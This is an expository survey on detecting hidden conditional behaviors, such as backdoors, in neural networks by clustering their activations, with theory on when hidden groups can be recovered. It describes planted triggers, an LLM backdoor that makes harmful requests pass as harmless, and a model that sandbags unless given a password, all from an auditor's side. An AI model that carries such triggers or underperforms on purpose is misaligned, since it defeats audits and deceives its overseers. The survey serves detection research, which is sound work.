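# Can unsupervised clustering of activations find hidden conditional behaviors of unknown number?

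## Hidden conditional behaviors and what it means to cluster activations

A hidden conditional behavior is something a machine-learning model does only under a certain condition, which the person examining the model does not know. The best-studied kind is the backdoor, which an attacker plants, usually by adding altered examples to the model's training data. The input feature that switches the behavior on is called the trigger. A backdoored model handles inputs without the trigger normally, so routine testing does not reveal the backdoor.

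One proposal for finding such behaviors is to cluster the network's activations. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called that layer's activation for the input. A clustering algorithm sorts points into groups of near neighbors. If inputs with a trigger produce activations unlike those of other inputs, the algorithm might group them together without any labeled examples. The auditor would then read through each group and look for what its inputs share. This approach is appealing because it seems to require no guess about the trigger. It is less clear how well it works when nobody knows how many hidden behaviors a model has, or how rarely their triggers appear.

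### A signature that turns reviews negative

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) planted a backdoor in a sentiment classifier, a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They copied some positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of each copy, labeled the copies negative and put them in the training set. After training, the network classified positive reviews as negative whenever they ended with the signature.

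The trigger can also be a whole sentence. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), the attacker inserts one at random positions in negative reviews and relabels them positive. In large language models, the condition need not be a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to produce a Voldemort quotation when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Another of their models slants its answers only if a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. They also count sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and the censorship of particular topics as hidden behaviors, since these too appear only under narrow conditions. The sandbagging model they examined answers multiple-choice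 questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, so the rare inputs bring out its real ability instead of the hidden behavior.

### The table and its missing column

Suppose an auditor runs n reviews through the classifier and records the activation of one chosen layer for each. This gives a table with n rows, one per review, and d columns, one per entry of the activation. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. A language model computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the auditor also has to choose a token position. Haselhorst and colleagues used the final token of the prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, d is 4,096.

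A hidden behavior adds one more column, which the auditor cannot see. In the film-review case, its entry for row i is "signed" or "unsigned". More generally, the entry is a number from 1 to K that identifies the input's group, meaning the true subpopulation of the data it belongs to. Group k makes up a share w_k of the rows, and the shares add up to 1. The share of rows that an attacker has poisoned, or that are otherwise out of the ordinary, is ε. With a single backdoor and perfectly uniform ordinary data, K would be 2 and the shares would be 1 − ε and ε. Ordinary data are never that uniform. Reviews of horror films or very short reviews may also form groups, and K counts these along with the group of triggered reviews.

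Clustering is an attempt to fill in the missing column from the other d columns. A cluster is a set that the algorithm puts together, and it may or may not coincide with a group.

### Sorting rows without labels

An auditor who had the missing column for even part of the table could train a supervised probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from an activation. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but training one requires examples of the behavior, and an auditor looking for unknown behaviors has none. The methods below don't need labeled examples.

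The simplest is k-means, which needs the number of clusters K in advance. It starts from K centers, typically data points picked at random. It assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can raise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centers, but Arthur and Vassilvitskii point out in *k-means++* that the final total can still be arbitrarily worse than the best possible. In one of their tests, they drew 10,000 points around 25 well-separated centers in 15 dimensions. Plain k-means with K = 25 ended, on average, with a total squared distance about 3,000 times as high as their own version, which spreads out the starting centers. The random starts had merged true groups, and the algorithm could not separate them again. The expected total for their version is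 at most 8(ln K + 2) times the best possible, but this bound doesn't guarantee that the clusters match the true groups.

A Gaussian mixture is a model of how the table came about. It supposes that chance first picks one of K components, component k with probability w_k, and then draws the row from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance matrix C_k, which records how the d entries vary and vary together. The task is to work back from the rows to the shares, means and covariances. The usual tool is expectation-maximization, or EM, which got its name and general theory from Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*. Starting from a guess at all the parameters, the expectation step computes the probability that row i came from component k:

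r_ik = w_k N(x_i; μ_k, C_k) / [w_1 N(x_i; μ_1, C_1) + … + w_K N(x_i; μ_K, C_K)]

Here x_i is row i and N is the normal density. The maximization step then re-estimates every share, mean and covariance, weighting row i by r_ik when it updates component k. Dempster and colleagues proved that no round lowers the likelihood, which is the density the model assigns to the observed data. EM can still stop at a solution that is not the best.

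K-means assigns each row to one cluster and measures distance the same way in every direction. A mixture allows partial membership and components that are large, small or stretched, but it needs more parameters. For d-dimensional activations, one covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is about 8.4 million when d is 4,096 and only 55 when d is 10. This is one reason auditors usually compress activations before clustering them; Chen and colleagues reduced theirs to ten dimensions.

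Anomaly scoring measures how unusual each row is, without sorting rows into groups. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is a row's distance from the mean of known normal data, scaled by the spread of those data in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, compares the density of points around a row with the density around its neighbors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests both on activations. Neither score needs a value of K. Each ranks inputs by how unusual they are, so inputs that trigger two unrelated hidden behaviors can appear next to each other in the ranking.

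### How to tell whether a detector works

Researchers who plant a trigger themselves know which inputs are triggered, so they can grade a detector against those labels. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low.

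Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when the hidden group is small. If 100 of 10,000 inputs carry the trigger (ε = 1%), a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, while one that catches 90 of the 100 but raises 495 false alarms is only about 95% accurate.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
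| Flags 90 triggered and 495 ordinary inputs | 94.95% | 15% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.925 |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy, but the other one cuts the auditor's reading from 10,000 inputs to 585 and keeps nearly everything worth finding, so it is useful even with an F1 of 0.26. Accuracy was also misleading in a comparison that Chen and colleagues ran on images of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. When they clustered the raw pixels instead of the activations, accuracy was 58.6% and F1 only 15.8%. For images labeled 1, accuracy was about the same, but F1 was 0.07% because the clustering found almost none of the poisoned images.

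AUROC, the last column, applies to detectors that give each input a score. It is the chance that a random triggered input scores above a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. A random ordering gets 0.5 whatever the share of triggered inputs, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing experiments with different ε. The same property can make a detector of rare things look better than it is. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives an example with rare positives in which AUROC is 0.95 while average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, is 0.32. For this reason, Liu and colleagues favor precision-recall curves for skewed data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule. They show that the area under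 the precision-recall curve can unduly reward improvements in parts of the data where positives are more common, which is a drawback when searching for rare triggers. A high AUROC is therefore best read as a good ranking, and the number of false alarms near the top needs checking separately.

An auditor in the field can compute none of these figures, since all of them require the missing column.

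### Three auditors

What the methods can achieve depends on what the auditor holds.

The training-set auditor has the suspect training data with their labels, but no examples known to be clean. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) addresses this setting, with "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger sentence, and so do Chen and colleagues. The labels are useful even though the attacker has falsified some of them. In the film-review case, every signed copy is labeled "negative", so the auditor can cluster the negative reviews alone, as Chen and colleagues did. They got clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller cluster, which held the signed copies, made up about 9% of the negative reviews and a smaller share of the whole training set.

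The trusted-data auditor has inputs known to produce only ordinary behavior and wants to know which new inputs produce something else. Johnston and colleagues built a test of this from language models that answer correctly when the prompt names one set of characters ("Alice" and similar) and follow a faulty rule when it names another ("Bob" and similar). The trusted data were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test data were harder questions with both kinds of name. A detector thus had to detect the faulty rule without flagging every hard question, much as it would in practice, where trusted data seldom match later inputs.

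The model-only auditor has the finished model and whatever prompts they can write or collect. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository is in this position. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, earlier defenses assumed knowledge of the trigger's form, access to the poisoned training set, or labeled examples of the behavior, none of which this auditor has. Their own method adds only a second public model, which the auditor assumes is clean. They train the second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still disagree.

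### The case for clustering, in five premises

The basic reason for optimism, from Chen and colleagues, is that a backdoored classifier gives the same label to a scathing review and a rave review with the trigger signature, but for different reasons, and that difference should be visible in the activations. Concluding that an auditor can use this to uncover an unknown number of hidden behaviors requires five premises. Any of them can fail while the others hold, and the sections below test each one against theorems and experiments.

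1. *Triggered inputs are in the sample.* For the training-set auditor this holds whenever the backdoor came from the training data. The model-only auditor has no such assurance. If one prompt in 100,000 carries the trigger, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. Haselhorst and colleagues in fact rely on this, since their method assumes that some 10,000 ordinary prompts will miss the trigger. Where that assumption is right, clustering the same prompts cannot turn up a triggered group.

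2. *Triggered inputs lie apart from the rest.* The usual name for this assumption is latent separability. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) offers a clean picture from toy models that read pairs of words: the activations form one cluster per sentiment, and the trigger word, although itself a positive word, sits in a place of its own. A larger model is less tidy. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) traces a backdoored Llama 2 chat model whose trigger makes it treat harmful requests as harmless ones. In the first layer, harmful requests look much alike with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21 the triggered requests have moved away from the other harmful ones and toward the harmless ones, and in layer 31 they resemble the harmless requests more. Whether the triggered inputs stand apart, and from what,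 depends on the layer.

3. *An algorithm can find the separation.* Groups can differ and still overlap too much for any method to tell them apart, and statisticians have worked out thresholds for when recovery is possible. Even above such a threshold, a fast method like k-means may settle on the wrong division.

4. *The auditor can estimate the number of groups.* The quantity that k-means minimizes is no help here, because its lowest possible value keeps falling as K grows and reaches zero when every point is its own cluster. Nor does getting two clusters prove that there are two groups. As Chen and colleagues observe, k-means with K = 2 splits clean data in two as well.

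5. *The auditor can match a cluster to a behavior.* With the signed reviews this was easy. The most prominent words in the smaller cluster included the signature itself along with "good" and "fun", odd company for reviews labeled negative, and one member read "Best indie of the year, so far". The model-only auditor has no false labels to give the game away. If the trigger is a combination of ordinary circumstances, such as a federal affiliation and a question about policy, the cluster may look like one more topic.

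## When hidden groups can be recovered in principle

No algorithm can find groups that the activations themselves do not pin down. Statisticians have studied this limit most fully for the Gaussian mixture, in which a row x has the density

p(x) = w_1 N(x; μ_1, C_1) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, C_K)

where the means μ_k are the groups' centers. Most of the results in this section put no limit on computing time, so where they rule recovery out, they rule it out for every method.

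### Whether the density fixes its components

With unlimited data, the auditor would know p exactly. A mixture model is identifiable if only one set of components could produce p. Finite Gaussian mixtures are identifiable, apart from the order in which the components are listed. Moitra and Valiant (2010), in *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, credit this result to Teicher, whose argument uses the tails of the density, far from all the centers. In one dimension, the component with the largest variance contributes almost all of the density far enough to the right (if variances tie, the one with the larger mean does). The tail therefore determines that component's mean, variance and share. Once that component is subtracted, the next one can be found the same way. Removing every component takes K subtractions, so p also determines the number of groups. However, real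 samples almost never include points that far out, and Moitra and Valiant point out that the argument is little help in working out how much data an estimate needs.

The uniqueness depends on the components being normal. *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering* (Aragam, Dan and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the components can have any shape, every distribution p splits into K parts in infinitely many ways. One way is to cut the space into K regions and let each component be p restricted to one region and rescaled to a total of 1. Weighted by the probability of landing in each region, these components add up to p exactly, wherever the cuts fall. For example, a single round cloud of activations is a mixture of its left and right halves, and also a mixture of seven slices.

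Ruling out such artificial cuts does not solve the problem. Aragam and colleagues take a mixture of three normal distributions and allow components of any shape with tails about as light as a normal's. The same density is then also a mixture of two components in three different ways, because any two of the three normals can count as one component. An auditor who knows that K = 2 still can't tell which way is right, even if the centers are far apart. Aragam and colleagues recover uniqueness by adding conditions on how the components are arranged. Their procedure fits far more than K normal distributions and then groups them into K sets, but it needs K as an input.

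### Detecting, estimating and labeling

An auditor might want to know whether there is more than one group, where the groups' centers are, or which group each row belongs to. The first goal, detection, is a hypothesis test. For example, *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models* (2014) tests a null hypothesis of one component against an alternative of two. Detection alone would tell the auditor little, since ordinary inputs already form several groups. Filling in the missing column requires the third goal, labeling each row with its group.

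Labeling rows needs the most separation, especially if every label must be correct. Two equal groups with standard deviation σ in every direction illustrate the gap between detection and labeling. In *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*, Banks, Moore and colleagues (2016) work out when detection becomes possible as n and d grow in proportion. For n = 50,000 and d = 4,096, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.07σ between the centers. Below that distance, no test can reliably tell the mixture from pure noise. Slightly above it, a test succeeds, but even an auditor who knew both centers exactly would mislabel about 30% of the rows because the groups overlap. Collecting more rows would make detection possible at smaller distances, but it would not reduce the labeling error at a given distance.

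Estimating the centers is different because more data can make up for less separation. Doss, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal estimation of high-dimensional location Gaussian mixtures*, let the centers overlap arbitrarily and note that estimation does not strictly require a minimum separation or a minimum share. But the amount of data needed can be very large. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures*, bound the estimation error when the covariance is known and all K centers are close together. Ignoring logarithms and the dimension, their bound is proportional to the spacing to the power −(2K − 1), divided by √n. With K = 3, halving the spacing multiplies the bound by 32, and offsetting that takes 1,024 times as many rows. If the groups instead come in close pairs that are far from one another, the bound grows by a factor of only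 8. Not knowing K makes estimation harder, because the error shrinks like n^(−1/4) when the fitted model has too many components, so halving it takes 16 times the data instead of four.

When there are many groups and their centers are very close, recovering them takes an unrealistic amount of data. For equal spherical groups, *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Regev and Vijayaraghavan, 2017) shows that if the centers are much less than σ√(log K) apart, the number of samples needed grows faster than any polynomial in K. Above a constant multiple of that distance, a polynomial number is enough. The proof of the lower bound places centers at random in about log K dimensions. For most of the resulting mixtures, there is another with clearly different centers but almost the same low-order moments, and telling the two apart takes a very large sample.

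*The EM Algorithm gives Sample-Optimality for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Kwon and Caramanis, 2020) shows that when the separation between centers is above the σ√(log K) level, about Kd/δ² samples are enough to locate the centers to within δ standard deviations, provided δ is at most 1/K. For K = 10, d = 4,096 and δ = 0.1, that is about four million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

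### The threshold for equal groups

For labeling, the cleanest results concern spherical groups of similar size. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models*, define the squared separation as

Δ² = (smallest squared distance between two centers) / (2σ²)

and write the threshold for labeling better than chance, with no limit on computing time, as

Δ² of order log K + √(dK log K / n).

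Both terms come out of a calculation that Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model*, carries out for two groups. Put the centers at θ and −θ, set σ = 1, and suppose someone has revealed every label except one. Flip the sign of the rows in the second group and average. The result is θ plus noise, and the noise has squared length of about d/n. Now label the last row by the sign of its inner product with this average. The signal in that product is |θ|², and the variance of the noise is about |θ|² + d/n, so the chance of a mistake is close to

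Φ( −|θ|² / √(|θ|² + d/n) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The |θ|² under the root is the row's own scatter along the line joining the centers. The d/n is there because the learned center is slightly wrong in each of d coordinates.

With K groups, each center is estimated from only n/K rows, so d/n becomes dK/n. Each row could also be assigned to any of K − 1 wrong centers, and the chance of each error has to fall below roughly 1/K. A normal tail shrinks exponentially in the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the squared ratio must be at least of order log K. When the row's own scatter is the main source of noise, the squared ratio is of order Δ², which gives the first term. When errors in the centers dominate, it is of order nΔ⁴/(dK), and solving for Δ² gives the second term.

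This argument is a heuristic, since the other labels are not known in practice. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024) prove in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* that exact k-means, meaning the partition with the smallest total squared distance, mislabels an exponentially small share of the rows once Δ² is a large enough constant times the threshold. When Δ² is below a smaller constant times the threshold, every method fails on some arrangement of the groups, provided K is not too small. Auditors do not run exact k-means. Computing it is NP-hard in the worst case, and fast algorithms can need more separation, as Carpentier and Verzelen (2026) note in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*.

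For 50,000 activations from a layer of width 4,096, and with all constants set to 1, the threshold comes to:

| K | log K | √(dK log K / n) | Threshold for Δ² | Distance between centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.7σ |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.7 | 4.6σ |

Constant factors matter at this scale, and Banks and colleagues give explicit ones for equal groups whose centers are drawn at random from a normal distribution, again with n and d growing in proportion. Converted to Δ², their formulas imply that for K = 10, detection and better-than-chance recovery are both impossible below about 2.0 and possible above about 8.2. For K = 100, the bounds are 8.7 and 21.7. The numbers in the table fall between these bounds and could be off by a factor of two.

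Even so, the distances between centers are surprisingly small. In 4,096 dimensions, two rows from the same group typically lie about 90.5σ apart. With centers 2.7σ apart, two rows from different groups are on average only 0.04σ farther from each other, while random variation changes any such distance by about 1σ. A single pair of rows therefore carries almost no information about whether the two belong to the same group, but combining thousands of rows makes labeling possible.

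More data shrinks only the second term. For K = 100 the two terms are equal at about 89,000 rows, and beyond that log K increasingly determines the limit. Reducing the dimension also shrinks the second term. In ten dimensions, the number Chen and colleagues used for their film reviews, it would be only 0.3 for K = 100, as long as the compression kept the centers as far apart relative to σ as they were before.

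With fewer rows, the auditor can label the rows without knowing accurately where the centers are. If K = 100 and n = 5,000, each group has 50 rows, and the threshold for Δ² rises to about 24, which puts the centers 6.9σ apart. Averaging 50 rows, even with perfect labels, locates a center only to within about 9σ. Even and colleagues note that a method that first estimates the centers accurately and then assigns rows to them would need Δ² of order dK/n, or about 82 here. Labeling can succeed at a smaller separation because the error in a center is spread over 4,096 directions, and very little of it lies along the lines between centers.

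Getting every row right requires the chance of a mistake on each row to fall below about 1/n, so log n replaces log K in both terms. In the running example, the threshold rises to about 13.8 for K = 10 and 20.2 for K = 100. *Cutoff for exact recovery of Gaussian mixture models* (Chen and Yang, 2020) reports that the probability of at least one error drops abruptly from nearly one to nearly zero at a critical separation. An auditor who plans to read through the clusters anyway doesn't need every row to be right.

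### Unequal groups

Hidden behaviors are unlikely to come in equal-sized groups. Even and colleagues assume that the largest group is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest, and their constants depend on that multiple. In the film-review example, the larger cluster was ten times the size of the smaller. If a trigger appears in one input out of a thousand and all the ordinary inputs form a single group, the ratio is 999.

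The size of the smallest group then matters more than K. A group with share w of n rows has wn rows for locating its center. With 50,000 rows, a 1% group has 500, the same as each of 100 equal groups. As a rough guide, an auditor looking for one 1% group should expect to need the separation in the K = 100 row of the table, even if there are only two groups.

The theorems also measure error as the share of all rows that are mislabeled. Like accuracy, this measure changes little when a small group is mislabeled. Nguyen and colleagues' error measure for centers weights each center by its share, so a badly misplaced center for a tiny group adds little to the measured error.

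### When each group has its own covariance

We have no reason to expect activations to form spherical groups, although assuming so is convenient. If all groups share a covariance that the auditor knows, the auditor can rescale the data to make every group spherical. But if each group has its own unknown covariance, the distance between centers is no longer the right measure of how different the groups are, because two groups could have the same center and differ only in shape.

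Moitra and Valiant measure how different two components are by their statistical distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If all the shares and all the pairwise distances exceed some minimum, their algorithm recovers every component. For any fixed number of components K, the time and number of samples it needs are polynomial in the dimension d and in the inverse of that minimum, but the degree of the polynomial grows with K.

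They also prove that some exponential growth in K is unavoidable. They construct two mixtures, each with K components whose shares and pairwise distances are at least 1/K. The components of one are not close to those of the other, yet the statistical distance between the full mixtures is at most of order e^(−K/30), so telling them apart takes on the order of e^(K/30) samples. This factor is only about 28 for K = 100 but about 22,000 for K = 300. The example relies on heavy overlap between components. Regev and Vijayaraghavan note that it is one-dimensional, with centers only about 1/√K apart.

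Groups that barely overlap avoid this need for data, but they can still be very hard to find. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, showed this with mixtures that look like one standard normal distribution in every direction except a single unknown one. Along that direction, the K groups are thin slices, stacked like pancakes. They choose the slices so that the mixture's first 2K − 1 moments match those of a normal distribution. For K = 10, the means, variances and all other moments up to order 19 can't be used to detect the groups. A random projection doesn't help either, since it almost always looks normal.

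About K log d samples contain enough information to identify such a mixture, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that any statistical-query algorithm needs a running time of at least d raised to a power proportional to K. These algorithms use only averages of bounded functions of the data, each known to limited accuracy. They include spectral methods, moment methods and EM.

This is a worst case, and a trigger need not produce anything like it. If triggered inputs have the same covariance as ordinary ones but a shifted center, the shift adds variance along its direction, a trace that the pancakes are built to hide. The original construction also uses some very small groups, with shares as low as 2^(−K). *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) shows that when all K shares are equal, the exponent falls from order K to order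 log K, though the difficulty is still more than polynomial. The paper also studies the case where all but a few shares are equal. With one odd group of share w, the number of samples needed to detect the pancakes is the sum of a term with an exponent of order log K and a term proportional to (log K)/w. At least for this detection problem, one rare group therefore adds samples only in proportion to its rarity.

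## What spectral and other fast methods recover

Exact k-means reaches the statistical threshold, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it. Auditors instead use polynomial-time methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data size. The most common are spectral methods, which cluster the data using the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from it. They do about as well as any method could when there are a few round groups, but when there are many groups, every known fast method needs more separation or more data than the statistical limit requires.

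### Projecting, then clustering

K centers span at most K dimensions, however large d is. If an algorithm could find those dimensions, it could discard all the noise in the others. The projection method tries to do this in three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the table of activations. This gives a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the table's total squared length lies along each.
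2. Keep the top K directions and record each row's coordinates along them, so that d columns become K.
3. Run k-means on the shortened rows.

If the auditor centers the columns beforehand, the first two steps are principal component analysis. Projecting the rows onto the ten dimensions that contain ten centers leaves the distances between the centers unchanged, but two rows from the same group then typically lie about 4.5σ apart instead of 90.5σ.

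Löffler, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model*, work out how many rows this method mislabels. Let D be the smallest distance between two centers. For spherical groups, the mislabeled share is with high probability at most about

exp(−D² / (8σ²))

and no method can guarantee a better exponent. For comparison, someone who knew the centers of two equal groups exactly would mislabel a share Φ(−D/(2σ)), which shrinks at the same exponential rate. When the separation is large, having to estimate the centers therefore costs almost nothing. The formula also gives a sharper condition for labeling every row correctly, which is that D exceeds σ√(8 log n). For n = 50,000 that is 9.3σ, compared with the 5.3σ implied by the earlier rough formula with its constants set to 1.

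This result assumes that K is known and fixed, that the groups have similar sizes and the same spherical noise, and that d is at most of the same order as n. A more general version lets K grow, but the separation it requires includes a factor of K^10.5, which is about 30 billion for K = 10. Löffler and colleagues attribute this mainly to their proof technique. Under milder conditions, they also prove a weaker bound on the error, of order K(1 + d/n)σ²/D². The separation required for this bound grows with K and with the inverse square root of the smallest group's relative size. If the smallest group is a hundredth of the average size, the required separation is ten times what it would be for equal-sized groups.

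Earlier analyses also required a clear gap between the informative singular values and the rest. This condition fails when the centers lie nearly on a line, because only one direction carries a strong signal and the other K − 1 are mostly noise. Löffler and colleagues' analysis doesn't require the gap because the method keeps each coordinate at its natural scale. Variants that rescale all K coordinates to the same size give the noisy directions as much influence as the strong one.

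The last step, k-means on K columns, can still be slow. Solving it exactly takes time of order n^(K² + 1), which is n^101 for ten groups. Löffler and colleagues show that an approximate solution is enough if the algorithm then updates the centers and reassigns every row once more. The running time of the approximate algorithm they cite is proportional to n but rises very steeply with K.

The projection method works well for round groups with distinct centers and similar spread. It can fail if the activations vary widely along a direction unrelated to the groups. For example, if the length of a review strongly affects its activation, the top direction will mostly reflect length. The method also misses groups that share a center and differ only in shape.

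### Clustering a similarity graph

The second method compares inputs in pairs and turns the comparisons into a graph:

1. Compute a similarity a_ij for every pair of rows. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / (2τ²)), which is near 1 for rows much closer than the bandwidth τ and near 0 for rows much farther apart.
2. Treat the similarities as the weights of links between inputs, and form the graph Laplacian L = S − A. Here A is the n-by-n table of similarities and S is a diagonal matrix of its row sums.
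3. Find the K eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each has one entry per input, so every input now has K coordinates.
4. Run k-means on these coordinates.

Suppose the graph consists of K connected pieces with no links between them. Then L has exactly K eigenvalues equal to zero, and their eigenvectors are constant on each piece. All the inputs in a piece therefore get the same K coordinates, so they are already grouped before k-means runs. With weak links between the pieces, inputs in the same piece still get similar coordinates.

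Spectral clustering can find groups of almost any shape, as long as chains of close neighbors connect the points within each group and few links join different groups. For example, it can use a similarity graph to separate two concentric rings, the standard illustration, which projection and k-means cannot separate because the rings have the same center.

This flexibility has drawbacks. For 50,000 inputs, the table A has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. In high dimensions, pairwise distances may also be a poor guide to which rows belong together. The bandwidth τ is also hard to choose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Consistency of Spectral Clustering under Generalized Gaussian Mixture Models*, conclude that it should be of the same order as the separation between the groups, which an auditor looking for unknown behaviors does not know. A much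 smaller value makes the similarities too sensitive to noise, and a much larger one makes them nearly all alike.

### Groups that are not normal

The main result of Zhang and colleagues concerns data in which an unknown, strictly increasing function has distorted each column. If the auditor could undo the distortions, the data would be a Gaussian mixture whose groups all have the same covariance. The observed columns can be skewed or have heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues apply the projection method directly to the distorted data, with one change that makes the scales of the K coordinates more even. They prove that the mislabeled share is, with high probability, at most a constant times

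(n + d) / (nR²)

where R is the smallest distance between two centers before the distortion, measured in within-group standard deviations. The constant grows with the severity of the distortion. The same bound holds for similarity tables built with a suitable kernel.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for spherical groups. Doubling the separation only divides the bound by four, and the theorem applies only to very large separations. Even with no distortion, R must be at least 253 for ten equal groups, and at least 160 for two groups with 1% and 99% of the data. The theorem also doesn't cover groups with different covariances, or ReLU, a common neural network operation that sets negative values to zero and so is not strictly increasing.

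Tests on real data give a better idea of ordinary performance. Zhang and colleagues ran their method on four biological and medical datasets, each with two to eight known groups, and gave it the correct number of groups each time. It mislabeled 18%, 26%, 28% and 27% of the points. The standard projection method did about as well on the first three datasets but mislabeled 47% of the points on the fourth.

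### When the top eigenvalues show nothing

The projection method works only if the top directions of the sample are related to the centers. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, describes an abrupt change in how the largest eigenvalue of a sample covariance matrix behaves when n and d are both large. This change is now known as the BBP transition.

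If there are no groups, the true variance is σ² in every direction. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix still differ, because the variance in d directions is estimated from only n rows. They range from σ²(1 − √(d/n))² to σ²(1 + √(d/n))². For n = 50,000 and d = 4,096, the range is 0.51σ² to 1.65σ².

Now suppose groups add extra variance θσ² along one direction. If θ is above √(d/n), which is 0.29 here, the largest eigenvalue rises above the others and its eigenvector points partly along the true direction. With θ = 0.5, for example, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.75σ². If θ is below 0.29, the largest eigenvalue stays at about 1.65σ², as if there were no groups, and its eigenvector is close to random.

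Two equal groups at distance D add a variance of D²/4 along the line between their centers. They cross the transition at D = 1.07σ, which is also the point at which detection by any method becomes possible. With K equal groups whose centers are equally far apart, the extra variance is divided among K − 1 directions. Each gets about Δ²/K in units of σ², where Δ² is the squared separation D²/(2σ²). The condition for the groups to show up is therefore

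Δ² > √(K²d/n)

This grows in proportion to K, while the statistical threshold for labeling grows more slowly.

### A barrier for fast methods in general

An auditor can avoid the BBP transition by comparing rows directly. Hierarchical clustering starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It succeeds if rows from the same group are reliably closer together than rows from different groups. The squared distance between two rows from the same group is about 2dσ² and typically varies by about 2√(2d)σ². If the rows come from different groups, the squared distance grows by 2Δ²σ². For this increase to be distinguishable from the variation, Δ² has to be at least of order √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096.

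Even and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time method can do much better than these two approaches. They consider estimators that are polynomials in the entries of the table, with degree up to about log n. To decide whether rows 1 and 2 belong to the same group, one such estimator is their inner product, which has degree 2. Multiplying the inner product of rows 1 and i by that of rows i and 2, and summing over all i, gives degree 4. Longer chains amount to repeated multiplication by the table of inner products, which is how computers usually find leading eigenvectors. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) explains that about log n rounds are enough when the leading eigenvalue is well separated from the rest. Polynomials of this degree therefore cover many spectral methods.

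A low-degree lower bound is a proof that all such polynomials fail. For K equally likely groups, a guess that ignores the data assigns probability 1/K to rows 1 and 2 being in the same group. Even and colleagues draw the centers from a normal distribution and prove that no polynomial in the class has a noticeably smaller mean squared error than that guess when Δ² is below the order of

min(√d, √(K²d/n))

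ignoring logarithms. The second term is the BBP transition. In the running example the barrier compares with the statistical threshold as follows, with constants set to 1:

| K | Statistical threshold for Δ² | Barrier for fast methods | Distance between centers at the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.4σ |
| 100 | 10.7 | 28.6 | 7.6σ |
| 300 | 17.5 | 64 | 11.3σ |

With K = 10 groups, the barrier lies below the statistical threshold, so requiring a fast method adds no difficulty. The two cross at around K = 17, and at K = 100 the barrier is 2.7 times as high as the threshold. The constants are unlikely to explain that difference, because the explicit bounds from Banks and colleagues guarantee that recovery is possible above 21.7 with unlimited computing time. The barrier reaches √d by K = 300 and rises no further, because comparing distances directly works above that level.

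The figures show how the barrier scales, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover this example. The theorem requires d to be at least (log n)^5, or about 148,000 for 50,000 rows, and it divides the √d term by (log n)^9.

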